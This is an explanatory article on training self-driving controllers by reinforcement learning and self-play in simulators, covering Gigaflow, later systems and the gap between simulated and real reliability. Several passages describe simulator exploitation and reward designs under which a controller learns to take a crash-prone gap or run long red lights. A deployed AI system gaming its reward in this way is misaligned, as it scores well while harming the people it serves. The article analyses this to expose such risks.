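# Training autonomous systems in simulators, and checking whether their reliability gains are real

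## What it means for a controller to teach itself in a simulator

A controller is the program that turns a machine's observations into its next action. In a self-driving car, it takes in camera images, distances to nearby objects and the car's speed, and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Engineers used to write most controllers by hand. Today the controller is usually a neural network (research papers call it a policy), and it learns its behaviour through practice. Much of that practice happens in a simulator, a program that computes what the machine would observe after each action.

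A controller teaches itself in a simulator in the sense that nobody tells it which action was right. People still build the simulator, decide what counts as success and choose when training stops. Simulators are appealing because a controller can gain decades of driving experience in hours, crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, and be replaced by a new version within days. But every simulator is an approximation, so a controller may cut its failure rate a hundredfold in the simulator and by far less on the road. The people who have to approve it see the simulated figure long before anyone can measure the real one.

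### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to more reward become more likely. For example, a controller might be learning to turn a car across oncoming traffic at a junction. It receives an observation that its own car is stationary and the nearest oncoming car is 50 metres away, approaching at 45 km/h, which leaves a gap of four seconds. It then picks an action, partly at random. Early in training it might go half the time and wait half the time. The simulator moves everything forward by a tenth of a second and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number the designers have tied to the outcome. They might give 10 points for clearing the junction, deduct 0.1 for each second of waiting and deduct 1,000 for a collision.

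The training algorithm updates the network after many such attempts. Suppose going into a four-second gap causes a collision once in 100 tries. The average reward for going is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −0.1. Waiting five seconds for a gap that is always safe earns 10 − 0.5, or 9.5. The algorithm therefore adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make waiting more probable. After enough repetitions, the car reliably lets four-second gaps go by. No one wrote a rule telling it to do so, but the behavior depends on the designers' choice of rewards and penalties. If the collision penalty were 10 instead of 1,000, going would earn an average of 9.8, and the same procedure would train the car to take the gap and crash once in 100 turns.

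*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this cycle. The goal is to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The controller also observes only part of the situation. A parked van may hide a cyclist whose exact position is stored in the simulator, so the controller has to do well on average over everything that might be behind the van.

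### Self-play and evolutionary search

A driving simulator also has to control the other cars. Engineers can replay recorded traffic, which does not react to the controller, or write rules, which are crude. In self-play, copies of the same controller drive the other cars. Zhang and colleagues define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, and they cite Go, chess, poker and video games as areas where it has produced strategies that surpass human expertise.

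A controller that learns to beat only its latest copy may lose to an older one. This can happen in games where, as in rock-paper-scissors, one strategy beats another, which beats a third, which beats the first. A common remedy is to keep a population of earlier controllers, draw opponents from it, and add each new controller once it has trained. Even so, self-play takes a lot of computation and can settle on poor strategies. For example, copies might all treat edging slightly forward as a claim to go first. They would clear the junction smoothly among themselves but might still hit a human driver who edged forward only to see better.

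*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of systems that combine neural networks with tree search, found no standard definition of self-play. In the original work on AlphaGo, the Go program, the term meant that the controller in training played against an older version of itself. The review found that many authors also use it for single-player tasks in which the controller did not learn by playing another version of itself.

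Evolutionary search instead varies the controller, scores the variants and keeps the best. *Maximum Mutation Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Control* (2020) describes one form, evolution strategies. The program creates many variants by adding random noise ε, scaled by a mutation rate σ, to the controller's parameters θ. It runs each variant through a whole episode and takes the total reward O as its score. The average of the noise vectors, each weighted by its score, (1/σ) E[O(θ + σε) ε], gives the direction in which the expected score rises. The search uses only the total reward from each episode, so at the junction it would record that one variant scored 9.5 and another about −1,000, but not which decision caused the crash.

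Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search are two ways to change the controller's parameters. Self-play supplies the other drivers, and engineers can combine it with either method.

### Why the practice happens in a simulator

All of these methods learn from failures and need a great many of them. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran an evolutionary search entirely on a real robot, the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 55 mm across and weighing 70 grams. The robot had to drive fast and straight around a small corridor without touching the walls. Each generation had 80 candidate networks. Each network drove the robot for 80 actions of 0.3 seconds, and the robot then moved randomly for five seconds so that the next network would not start where the last had stopped. Each candidate therefore took 29 seconds, and each generation about 39 minutes.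 Near-optimal driving appeared around the 50th generation, and 100 generations took about 65 hours.

This task was about as easy as any in mobile robotics. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, estimated that a typical evolutionary run needs hundreds of thousands of assessments. At 29 seconds each, 100,000 assessments would take a robot 34 days of continuous operation. Floreano and Mondada noted that most robots of the time tended to break down under continuous use, but their Khepera ran for weeks and spent most of that time crashing into things. A car cannot survive weeks of crashes, and an untrained controller would probably cause them because it begins by acting more or less at random.

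A controller can gather experience much faster in a simulator than on a real robot. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, simulated the same robot and ran 1,000 evaluations, each of two 20-second trials, in about 40 minutes on one workstation. That is eleven hours of driving at roughly 17 times real speed. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that present simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Even at real speed, four thousand simulated robots gather 167 days of experience in an hour. Engineers can also repeat a simulated situation exactly, which real hardware does not allow.

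Even then, some researchers argued against simulation. Floreano and Mondada argued that a real camera captures a scene faster than a computer can simulate one, and that months of specialist programming might cost more than a robot. Faster hardware has weakened the first argument, but the second still holds where the physics or people's behavior is hard to model.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff argued in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1993) that designing robot controllers by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as complexity grows, and proposed evolving them instead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned in 1992 of "a near certainty" that programs which work on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. The term "reality gap" dates from this period and appears in the title of the 1995 Khepera paper, whose experiments showed that Brooks's warning did not hold for a simple robot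 and a carefully measured simulation. Self-play came to public notice with Go in 2016. Simulators then moved to graphics processors, four-legged robots trained in them learnt to cross rough ground, and by 2023 drone controllers trained in simulation had beaten human champions at racing. Gigaflow applies these methods to driving, with copies of one controller driving every car in its simulator.

### Reliability, score and the two gaps

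Practice in a simulator raises a controller's score, but whoever approves the machine wants to know its reliability, which is a different quantity. Adams, in the NASA note *Reliability*, defines it as the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure for a given period under given conditions. A reliability statement that lacks any of these parts is incomplete. One complete example in the note gives an aircraft navigation unit a reliability of 0.9991 for the next 10 hours in flight.

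Exposure can be measured in units other than time. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), from a reference work on systems engineering, also allows miles, landings or cycles of operation, and calls for an explicit definition of failure. *Reliability and Availability Definitions* (1999) adds "natural units" such as telephone calls or jobs, and uses "failure intensity" for the number of failures per unit. For a car, reliability might be defined as the probability of driving 10,000 km on dry urban roads in daylight without a collision that the controller caused. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the reliability over d kilometres is e^(−λd). At one failure per million kilometres, the reliability over 10,000 km is 0.990.

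An average lifetime can be misleading on its own. Adams compares two products that both last 100 hours on average. One fails at a constant rate and has a 0.905 chance of surviving the first 10 hours. The other has lifetimes that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours, and its chance of surviving the same period is 0.988.

What training optimises is the expected score J, the average discounted total reward over many runs of one controller in one environment. J_sim is its value in the simulator and J_real its value in reality. A higher J does not guarantee higher reliability: with the collision penalty of 10 in the junction example, the car that crashes once in 100 turns has the better score. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between the two values:

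G = |J_sim − J_real|

A small gap does not prove that a controller is good, since one that drives into the first wall in both the simulator and the real world has a gap of zero. Because the gap is an absolute value, it also hides whether the simulated score is too low or too high, and too high is the dangerous case. A simulated reward can also use information that no sensor on the real machine supplies, such as the exact moment of contact in a collision, so the simulated and real scores may not measure quite the same thing.

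The reality gap is the set of differences between the simulator and the real environment, and it causes the performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues define it formally by taking situations and actions from real operation, comparing the simulator's distribution of next states with the real one, and averaging the divergence. They do the same for sensor readings. The result describes the simulator and the real environment, whereas the performance gap also depends on the controller. Two controllers trained in the same simulator can transfer very differently if one relies on badly modelled friction and the other avoids it. A controller that tolerates the differences can therefore work in reality even though the reality gap remains, which matters because no one can remove the gap entirely.

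### Where the reality gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues list more than a dozen sources of mismatch between simulators and reality, each with a symptom an engineer might see on the real machine. Four of these sources matter most here.

| Source | Common simplification in the simulator | Symptom in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Point contacts and simple friction, where real materials deform, stick and slip | A gripper loses hold of an object that slips unexpectedly |
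| Sensing | Random noise of fixed size, where real noise varies with distance, light, temperature and motion | The controller fits the simple noise and fails under the real kind |
| Actuation | Motors that deliver the commanded force at once | Movements come out jerky, late or unstable, above all at high speed |
| Human behaviour | People as simple agents with preset motions and basic reactions | The controller takes advantage of reactions that real people do not show |

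The survey includes human behaviour under dynamics because pedestrians are moving objects that a robot must deal with. For road traffic, human behaviour deserves its own category. Self-play makes the mismatch with real people worse because the simulated people are copies of the controller. The survey's remaining category is system design, which covers differences such as lost messages between components and safety cut-outs that exist on the real robot but not in the simulator. Some of these differences also change with time. A battery's voltage drops with load and age, which lowers the force the motors can deliver, and parts wear, so a simulator that matched the machine in spring may not match it in autumn.

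One response is to learn the simulator from data. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the controller would observe after each action, and developers train it on recordings instead of writing out physical equations. Since the recordings can come from the real environment, the reality gap may be smaller. But errors compound over long predictions because each predicted observation feeds into the next. Aljalbout and colleagues add that world models perform poorly in new environments and need a lot of data. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so a world model has the least training data for the situations that determine the failure rate.

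### Three claims about an improved controller

Suppose engineers replace version A of a driving controller with version B and announce that B is a hundred times safer. This can mean that B is that much safer in the simulator, that it is that much safer in reality, or that someone has shown the real improvement. People often confuse these three claims, which need different evidence.

Improvement in the simulator is the easy one to establish, since it takes only more simulated driving. Its relation to real improvement is a matter of subtraction. Write g for J_sim − J_real, the performance gap with its sign kept. Then

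J_real(B) − J_real(A) = [J_sim(B) − J_sim(A)] − [g(B) − g(A)]

The real gain is the simulated gain minus the growth in the gap. Training raises J_sim by any available route, including simulator exploitation, which is scoring well through an error or omission in the simulator or its reward. Any gain of that kind increases g by the same amount. The same subtraction works for failure rates. If A fails 100 times per million kilometres in the simulator and 120 times on the road, while B fails once in the simulator and 60 times on the road, then B's failure rate is a hundredth of A's in simulation but half of A's in reality. The gap has grown from 20 failures to 59, although the simulator has not changed.

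The gain on the real robot can also vanish. In a simulation without noise, Jakobi and colleagues evolved a Khepera controller that scored well by circling the arena with turns of exactly ninety degrees. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit obstacles on the side where its network could not detect them. Controllers evolved with noise at the level measured on the real robot matched their simulated behaviour better, averaging 8 out of 10 for the match, against 6.2 for those evolved without noise on the same task. Jakobi and colleagues gave these marks by eye, and each average covers five runs.

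Showing that an improvement is real requires operating the system in the real world, usually for longer than people expect. Suppose version B drives 10,000 km on the road without a failure. At the real failure rates imagined above, B has a 55% chance of doing this and the old version A has a 30% chance, so the result barely distinguishes them, even though B is twice as reliable. Until B has a long enough record on the road, its hundredfold gain is an unverified reliability gain, meaning a fall in the failure rate measured only in simulation.

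## Training by self-play: the choices and what they produce

Gigaflow is a driving simulator and training system built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it to train a controller without any human driving data. The controller averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but only in the simulator, so this reliability gain is unverified. Judging it requires knowing what the simulated world contained, what the controller was rewarded for, who drove the other cars and how the network learned from the results. Later systems have changed some of these choices.

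### The world

Gigaflow's roads come from eight maps of synthetic towns made for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each map has between 4 and 40 km of lanes, for a total of 136 km. The program stretches, skews and mirrors the maps to produce 128 variants. It then places between 1 and 150 road users at random spots and gives each a destination, with up to three waypoints. Traffic jams and merges arise without scripted scenarios, because many cars are heading to different places on the same roads.

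The controller receives numbers instead of images. It gets its own speed and steering angle, its position in the lane, points along the nearby lanes and road edges, and the state of nearby traffic lights. It also gets the size, position, direction and speed of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, but not where they are going. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

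Gigaflow's simulated world is also unreliable by design. A fifth of episodes have no working traffic lights. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Gigaflow leaves these cars' experience out of the training data, so the controller has to cope with bad drivers but is not trained on their mistakes.

### One network, many drivers

A single network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, but their rewards differ. The reward has nine terms, which cover reaching destinations, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane position, forward progress, reversing, red lights and time spent. At the start of each episode, the program draws most of the weights at random, separately for each road user. Reaching a destination always adds 1 point. A collision subtracts α + 0.1v points, where v is the speed in metres per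 second and α can be anything from 0 to 3. At 10 m/s, one driver might lose 1 point for a crash and another might lose 4 for the same crash.

Each road user's weights are part of the network's input, so the same network can drive cautiously for one and recklessly for another. The other road users' weights are hidden, so a driver approaching a junction cannot tell whether an oncoming car will obey a red light and has to be ready for either. Engineers can make the trained network drive carefully by changing the weights in its input, without training it further.

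Even a reward this detailed can produce unwanted behaviour. Gigaflow keeps every red light to 10 seconds or less because of the discount factor, which is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds. Suppose a destination worth 1 point lies just beyond the light. Waiting 10 seconds lowers the destination's value by about 3%, so a penalty of 0.04 for running the light is enough to make the car wait. Waiting two minutes would lower the value by 33%, and any car with a penalty below 0.33 would score higher by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that controllers trained on short lights also waited at longer ones in tests.

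### The update and the discarded samples

Gigaflow updates the network using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from the present situation. The advantage, A, of an action is how much more reward followed than the critic predicted. In the junction example, the critic might predict 9 points as the car pulls up. If the car waits and receives 9.5, waiting has an advantage of 0.5, so the update makes waiting more likely.

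PPO also limits how much it can learn from one batch of experience. It maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) A)

where r is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. If the car used to wait half the time, the formula gives credit for raising that to 60% and nothing for going further. The program then gathers new experience with the updated network and repeats the process. Without some such limit, a few lucky or unlucky runs could wreck behaviour that had taken days to learn.

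Most driving teaches the network very little. A car on an empty straight road earns almost exactly what the critic predicted, so the advantage is close to zero and the update barely changes the network. Gigaflow discards every sample whose advantage is smaller than 1% of a running average of the largest. This removes about 80% of samples over the whole run and raises the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. In a comparison that used about 30% of the full computing budget, a controller trained without the filter also performed worse, failing to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

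### What 9,500 simulated years contain

On one machine with eight graphics processors, Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once and produces 42 years of driving, or 7.2 million km, every hour. A full training run takes a trillion steps and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost below $5 per million km at public cloud rates, so the whole run costs less than $8,000.

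All of this driving takes place on 136 km of road, so the simulated cars pass over each kilometre almost 12 million times on average. Counting the stretched and mirrored variants as separate roads raises the total to roughly 2,200 km, but the cars still cover each kilometre more than 700,000 times. The traffic, the lights and the drivers' temperaments change between passes, but a controller cannot learn about a type of junction that is missing from all eight maps, however many passes it makes. The filter also suggests that much of the driving taught the network little, since the critic had already predicted the outcome of about four-fifths of the samples. That leaves something like 1,900 years of driving from which the network still had much to learn.

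Some skills take a lot of repetition to learn. In one of Gigaflow's diagnostic tests, an obstruction forces several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, they sometimes merged from the far lane, and after 100 billion, all of them got through every time.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained controllers on between 10 and 50,000 short traffic scenes taken from recordings, in training runs of 20 billion steps. The controller trained on 10 scenes caused a collision in 14% of test runs, compared with 0.7% for the one trained on 50,000. Years of simulated experience are therefore a poor measure of preparation unless one also knows how many different situations they included.

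### What the incident rate and the benchmarks measured

The figure of 3 million km comes from an easier version of the training world. Each world held 50 cars driven by copies of the same controller, all set to drive cautiously, with the collision weight at its maximum of 3. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and used CARLA's regular traffic lights. They let the controller decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and added 10 cm to each side of the vehicles as the drivers perceived them. An incident was any collision or any departure from the road. They calculated the average of 17.5 years between incidents by adding up the driving time of many cars in ten-minute episodes.

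The result therefore measures how often careful copies of one driving policy hit each other or leave the road in an orderly version of the simulated world they trained in. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare it with figures for human drivers in the United States, who average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash nationally and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. The human drivers shared the road with strangers, some of them careless, and their figures use a different definition of a crash. Confirming the Gigaflow rate on real roads would take several million kilometres of driving.

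A rate this low also depends on how well the simulator detects crashes. As real driving errors became rare in training, software faults came to account for most of the recorded incidents. For example, some cars appeared to leave the road because the map files had gaps under a millimetre wide between lanes. The developers watched videos of collisions and off-road events and fixed the faults. This is a good way to remove false crashes, but it cannot reveal crashes that the simulator failed to record.

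Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also ran the controller in three outside benchmarks, and it beat the best earlier programs in all of them. These benchmarks are also simulators, and two of them start from recordings of real traffic.

| Benchmark | Who else is on the road | Extent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rule-based cars and hand-designed emergencies, such as a pedestrian darting out | Routes of 1 to 3 km | 92 out of 100 on the Longest6 routes, against 83 for the best earlier program |
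| nuPlan | Cars that start where recorded cars were and then follow rules; pedestrians who repeat recorded movements | 1,118 scenes of up to 14 seconds | 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2; 15 collisions |
| Waymax | Cars that follow recorded paths at speeds set by rules | 44,097 scenes of 8 seconds | 187 collisions |

CARLA supplied the training maps, so its roads were probably familiar to the controller. The other two benchmarks tested it on real street layouts it had never seen, with errors in the recorded positions and traffic lights, so they are better evidence that it can generalise. Neither included a person who could react to the controller. Recordings set where the other cars started and, in Waymax, the paths they took, while a formula determined when they braked.

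Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the controller's 187 collisions in Waymax. They attributed more than half to unavoidable behaviour by other cars, such as swerving into the controller's car, and found that 42% of the scenes began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping. They counted only five collisions as avoidable and the controller's fault. The Waymax scenes add up to 98 hours of driving, so the controller caused about one avoidable collision every 20 hours, compared with one incident of any kind in 17.5 years when it drove among copies of itself. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the recorded scenes have noisier data and begin in the middle of traffic. Still, a difference of several thousandfold shows how much an incident rate can depend on the surroundings and on who drives the other cars.

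Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their work was entirely in simulation and that nobody should claim such controllers work in the physical world until engineers have transferred them there. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a similar system from the University of Tartu that fell short of Gigaflow's performance even in simulation.

### Speed against detail

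Gigaflow is fast because it doesn't render camera images. CARLA can render realistic ones, but *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of such simulators at tens of frames per second. At 30 frames per second, one copy of the simulator would need about 1,000 years to produce a trillion frames. Simulators built for self-play therefore usually skip the images and give the controller a list of positions and speeds.

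The list is quicker to produce and makes driving easier to learn, but a real car doesn't have one. It can include a cyclist hidden behind a van, and it gives the exact speed of every car nearby. A controller trained on such a list may depend on information that real sensors cannot supply. Two systems from 2026 use camera images in self-play by rendering a much simpler world, in which cars and people are plain coloured boxes.

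In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built Gigapixel. They first trained a teacher by self-play, using exact positions. A student that saw only images then drove every car, while the program computed what the teacher would have done in each situation and trained the student to match it. Because the student was driving, it encountered the problems its own driving caused and learned how the teacher would recover from them. Finally, they retrained only the image-processing part of the network, using pairs of simulated and real images.

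In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the student averaged 38.5 points. The same network design averaged 35.7 when trained on human driving alone and 38.1 when that training also included extra simulated data. On the most difficult scenes, however, the student scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the network trained on human driving alone.

Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, object to using a teacher that knows more than the student can see. If the teacher slows down for a cyclist hidden behind a van, the student has to learn to brake for a van that looks like any other. They instead train the controller directly on images with ordinary PPO, over 50 billion steps and about 35 million km. The controller drove nearly as well as one given exact positions, and better on street layouts taken from real recordings. It also learned to slow down where its view was blocked, which a controller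 that always knows what is behind the van has no reason to learn.

Rowe and colleagues considered training from images by trial and error but judged that it would take too much computation. Their finding is compatible with that of Yin and colleagues, who used a small network, because Rowe and colleagues wanted to train a large one of the kind used to drive from real cameras. Yin and colleagues have not yet adapted their network to real images.

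| System | What the controller receives | Hardware | Steps per second, all road users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Positions and speeds | Eight graphics processors | 1.2 million |
| TerraZero | Positions and speeds | Eight graphics processors | 2.8 million |
| PufferDrive, used by Cornelisse and colleagues | Positions and speeds | One consumer graphics processor | 390,000 |
| Gigapixel | Images of a simplified world | One graphics processor | 50,000 |
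| Pictura | Images of a simplified world | One graphics processor | Up to 500,000 |

These speeds are only a rough guide because the processors and step lengths differ. A step covers 0.3 seconds of driving in Gigaflow and 0.1 seconds in the experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues. Published comparisons can also mislead. Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow at 530,000 steps per second, which matches its speed without the filter that discards uninformative samples. With the filter, Gigaflow is more than twice as fast.

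### Who drives the other cars

Copies of the controller make convenient traffic. They react to what the controller does, require no data collection, and become harder to deal with as training goes on. Their weakness is that they all behave alike, although Gigaflow's random weights reduce this.

Recorded traffic is realistic because it comes from human drivers, but it doesn't react to the controller. If the controller stops where the original driver kept going, the recorded car behind will drive into it.

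Rule-based cars do react, in a limited way. Most follow some version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration to

a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the distance to the car ahead, and s* the distance the driver wants to keep. The constant a is the car's maximum acceleration, and δ is usually 4. On an empty road, the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. As it closes in on another car, the last term grows and the car brakes. The model doesn't include drivers waving others through or failing to notice them.

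Controllers tend to do best in the kind of traffic they trained in. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some controllers entirely among replayed human drivers. These controllers caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of runs with other replayed drivers, but in 0.8 to 1.2% of runs when copies of themselves drove all the cars.

TerraZero's scenes combine copies of the controller with rule-based cars in several driving styles, parked vehicles, crashed cars, roadworks and pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings. Wu and colleagues included the rule-based traffic partly to stop the copies from settling into habits that work only because everyone shares them. They also criticise Gigaflow for its small set of synthetic maps and for leaving out things like roadworks. TerraZero takes its road layouts from recordings in real cities and generates new traffic for them, so one map can supply practically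 unlimited scenes.

TerraZero scored 94.19 on the nuPlan benchmark, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. This is weak evidence that the richer simulated world helped, since TerraZero had trained on nuPlan's own maps and Gigaflow had not. Wu and colleagues report that TerraZero also came first on InterPlan, a set of rarer scenes with roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers. Handling such scenes is closer to what the extra variety was meant to achieve.

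These scores cannot be used to compare the controllers with human drivers. Replaying the human driver's original route scores only 82.05 on nuPlan, probably because the rule-based cars around the replayed car do not move as the real ones did.

### Why habits learned among copies can fail with people

In games like chess and Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect strategy guarantees at least a certain result, even against an opponent who plays strangely. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that driving is different, because road users mostly want to avoid the same accidents and need to coordinate.

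Coordination problems often have several equally good solutions. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow street. They pass safely if both move to their right or both move to their left, but crash if one moves to its right and the other to its left. Copies of a controller trained together will settle on one side, and either side earns the same reward. A controller that learned to go left could pass its copies safely every time and still crash into a human driver who goes right.

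Designers can rule out this mistake by penalising driving on the wrong side. Writing down every custom that people rely on is harder, such as whether a driver who edges forward at a junction is claiming the right to go first. More self-play does not correct a wrong guess about a custom, because the guess works every time copies of the system meet each other.

Cornelisse and colleagues note that Gigaflow needed nine reward terms, along with its random variations, to produce natural driving. The alternative is to use examples of human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and guides its controllers with a large model trained on recorded traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues set out to find how little human data would be enough.

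### Thirty minutes of human driving

The training scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic recordings. Each scene lasts nine seconds and has up to 32 simulated road users, which start where the recorded ones did and try to reach the same places. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. It was kept as simple as possible so that any human-like behaviour would have to come from the data.

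The method has two stages. First, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a network to imitate the person driving the recording car in 200 scenes, which add up to 30 minutes. This imitator was a poor driver. On its own, it reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes. They then froze it and trained a new controller by self-play, adding a penalty for straying from the imitator's habits:

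loss = PPO loss + λ D(imitator ‖ controller)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ was 0.075. If the imitator waits at a junction 90% of the time and the controller waits half the time, D is 0.37. If the controller waits only 10% of the time, D rises to 1.76. The penalty is small enough that the controller can depart from the imitator's behaviour when copying it would cause a crash. When two ways of driving earn about the same reward, the penalty favours the more human-like one.

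Each controller practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested it on 10,000 scenes it had not trained on. In one test, copies of the controller moved every road user. In another, the controller drove one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the controller's fault if the controller was moving towards the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it.

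| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed humans | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Left the road among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, imitation without self-play | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

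When trained without human data, the controller collided in 1.0% of runs among copies of itself and in 2.7% among recorded human drivers. Some of the difference arises because recorded cars cannot brake to avoid a collision. But adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training data cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% against the same recorded cars, so much of the problem must have been how the controller drove. The controller trained with this data also did better than a network trained only to imitate 52 days of driving.

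The at-fault collisions also became less violent. Adding human data reduced the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely, from 23% to 2%. The controller drove less hastily with human data. It took an average of 6.4 seconds to reach its goal, up from 3.8, left more room, and gave way at junctions.

Along with the improvement, the controller left the road more often, in 1.4% of runs instead of 0.6%, and the share of runs it completed without any failure stayed at about 97%. Total collisions fell by less than at-fault collisions, so those counted as somebody else's fault rose from about 0.6% to 1.3%. The margins of error are large enough to explain some of that rise. A slower car is also more likely to be hit from behind by a replayed vehicle that cannot brake, and the fault rule does not count such a collision against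 the controller even if the controller had just cut in.

A failure rate of 0.7% is also not low in itself. With runs of 6.4 seconds, it amounts to about one at-fault collision every 15 minutes of driving. On the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed, the controllers trained with human data on all 50,000 scenes caused collisions in 2.1 to 3.0% of runs, and the one trained without human data did so in 4.9%. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open whether any of these results would carry over to real roads, where other drivers can change what they do.

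## Preparing a simulator-trained controller for real hardware

A real car's brakes, steering and sensors behave differently from those of the simulated car its controller was trained on. To deal with these differences, teams usually measure the real car first, then correct the simulator where its predictions are wrong, vary in simulation whatever they are still unsure about, train the controller to work out its conditions as it drives, and finally let it keep learning on the real car. Each of these methods has its own drawbacks and ways of failing.

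### Measuring the machine

In system identification, engineers record how the real machine responds to known commands. They then look for the simulator parameters θ that reproduce the recording best:

θ̂ = argmin Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − f_θ(sₜ, aₜ)‖²

Here sₜ is the measured state at step t, aₜ is the command, and f_θ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. For a single braking test, the fit is a one-line calculation. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in v²/(2μg) metres, where v is its speed when braking starts, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². If the car stops from 15 m/s (54 km/h) in 22.9 m, μ must be 0.50.

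*Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) describes an early success by Tan and colleagues, who measured how a four-legged robot's motors responded and how late its sensor readings arrived. After they added both to the simulator, their controller worked on the real robot.

Identification takes time on the machine, and the most informative tests often strain it, because gentle driving reveals little about hard braking. Typically, identification fails when the fit gives one parameter a wrong value to make up for an effect the simulator lacks. Suppose the car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and the simulator has no such delay. In the test, the car then covered 4.5 m of its 22.9 m stopping distance before it began to slow, and the true friction coefficient is 0.62. The fitted value of 0.50 still reproduces the measured stopping distance. But at 5 m/s, the simulator predicts a stop in 2.5 m, while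 the real car needs 3.5 m.

It is hard to know when to stop measuring. *Reticulating Splines*, a set of course notes on control theory, says that no one knows how accurate a simulator has to be. It mentions an autonomous driving study in which a crude model of the car's motion did as well as a more accurate one.

### Correcting the simulator with its own errors

Some effects have no parameter to fit. Engineers can instead record the differences between the simulator's predictions and the real machine's behaviour, and train a small model to predict them. The corrected simulator adds this residual model, r, to the original equations:

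next state = f_θ(s, a) + r(s, a)

In the braking test, a residual model could learn that the car barely slows for the first 0.3 seconds if its input includes the most recent commands. A related approach replaces only the motor equations with a network trained on recordings of the real motors. The survey *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) reports that walking controllers trained with such motor models and varied physics now routinely work on real legged robots without further training. Tasks that involve contact, soft materials or vision usually still need some real data.

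A residual model needs recordings that cover what the new controller will do. Like a learned world model, it is least reliable where recordings are scarce, such as during a skid. Retraining also changes the controller's behavior, which can lead it into situations the recordings don't cover.

Even small errors may matter over a long run. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) gives a bound on how far they can distort V, the total discounted reward that a controller can expect from a given state:

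average |V_real − V_sim| ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × average one-step error

R_max is the largest reward for one step. The one-step error is the sum of the differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier is 9,900 R_max, so a one-step error of 0.01 could change the expected total by 99 R_max, when the maximum possible total is 100 R_max. Real errors partly cancel and usually do less damage than this, but accuracy from one step to the next is still weak evidence that a simulator is accurate over a whole journey.

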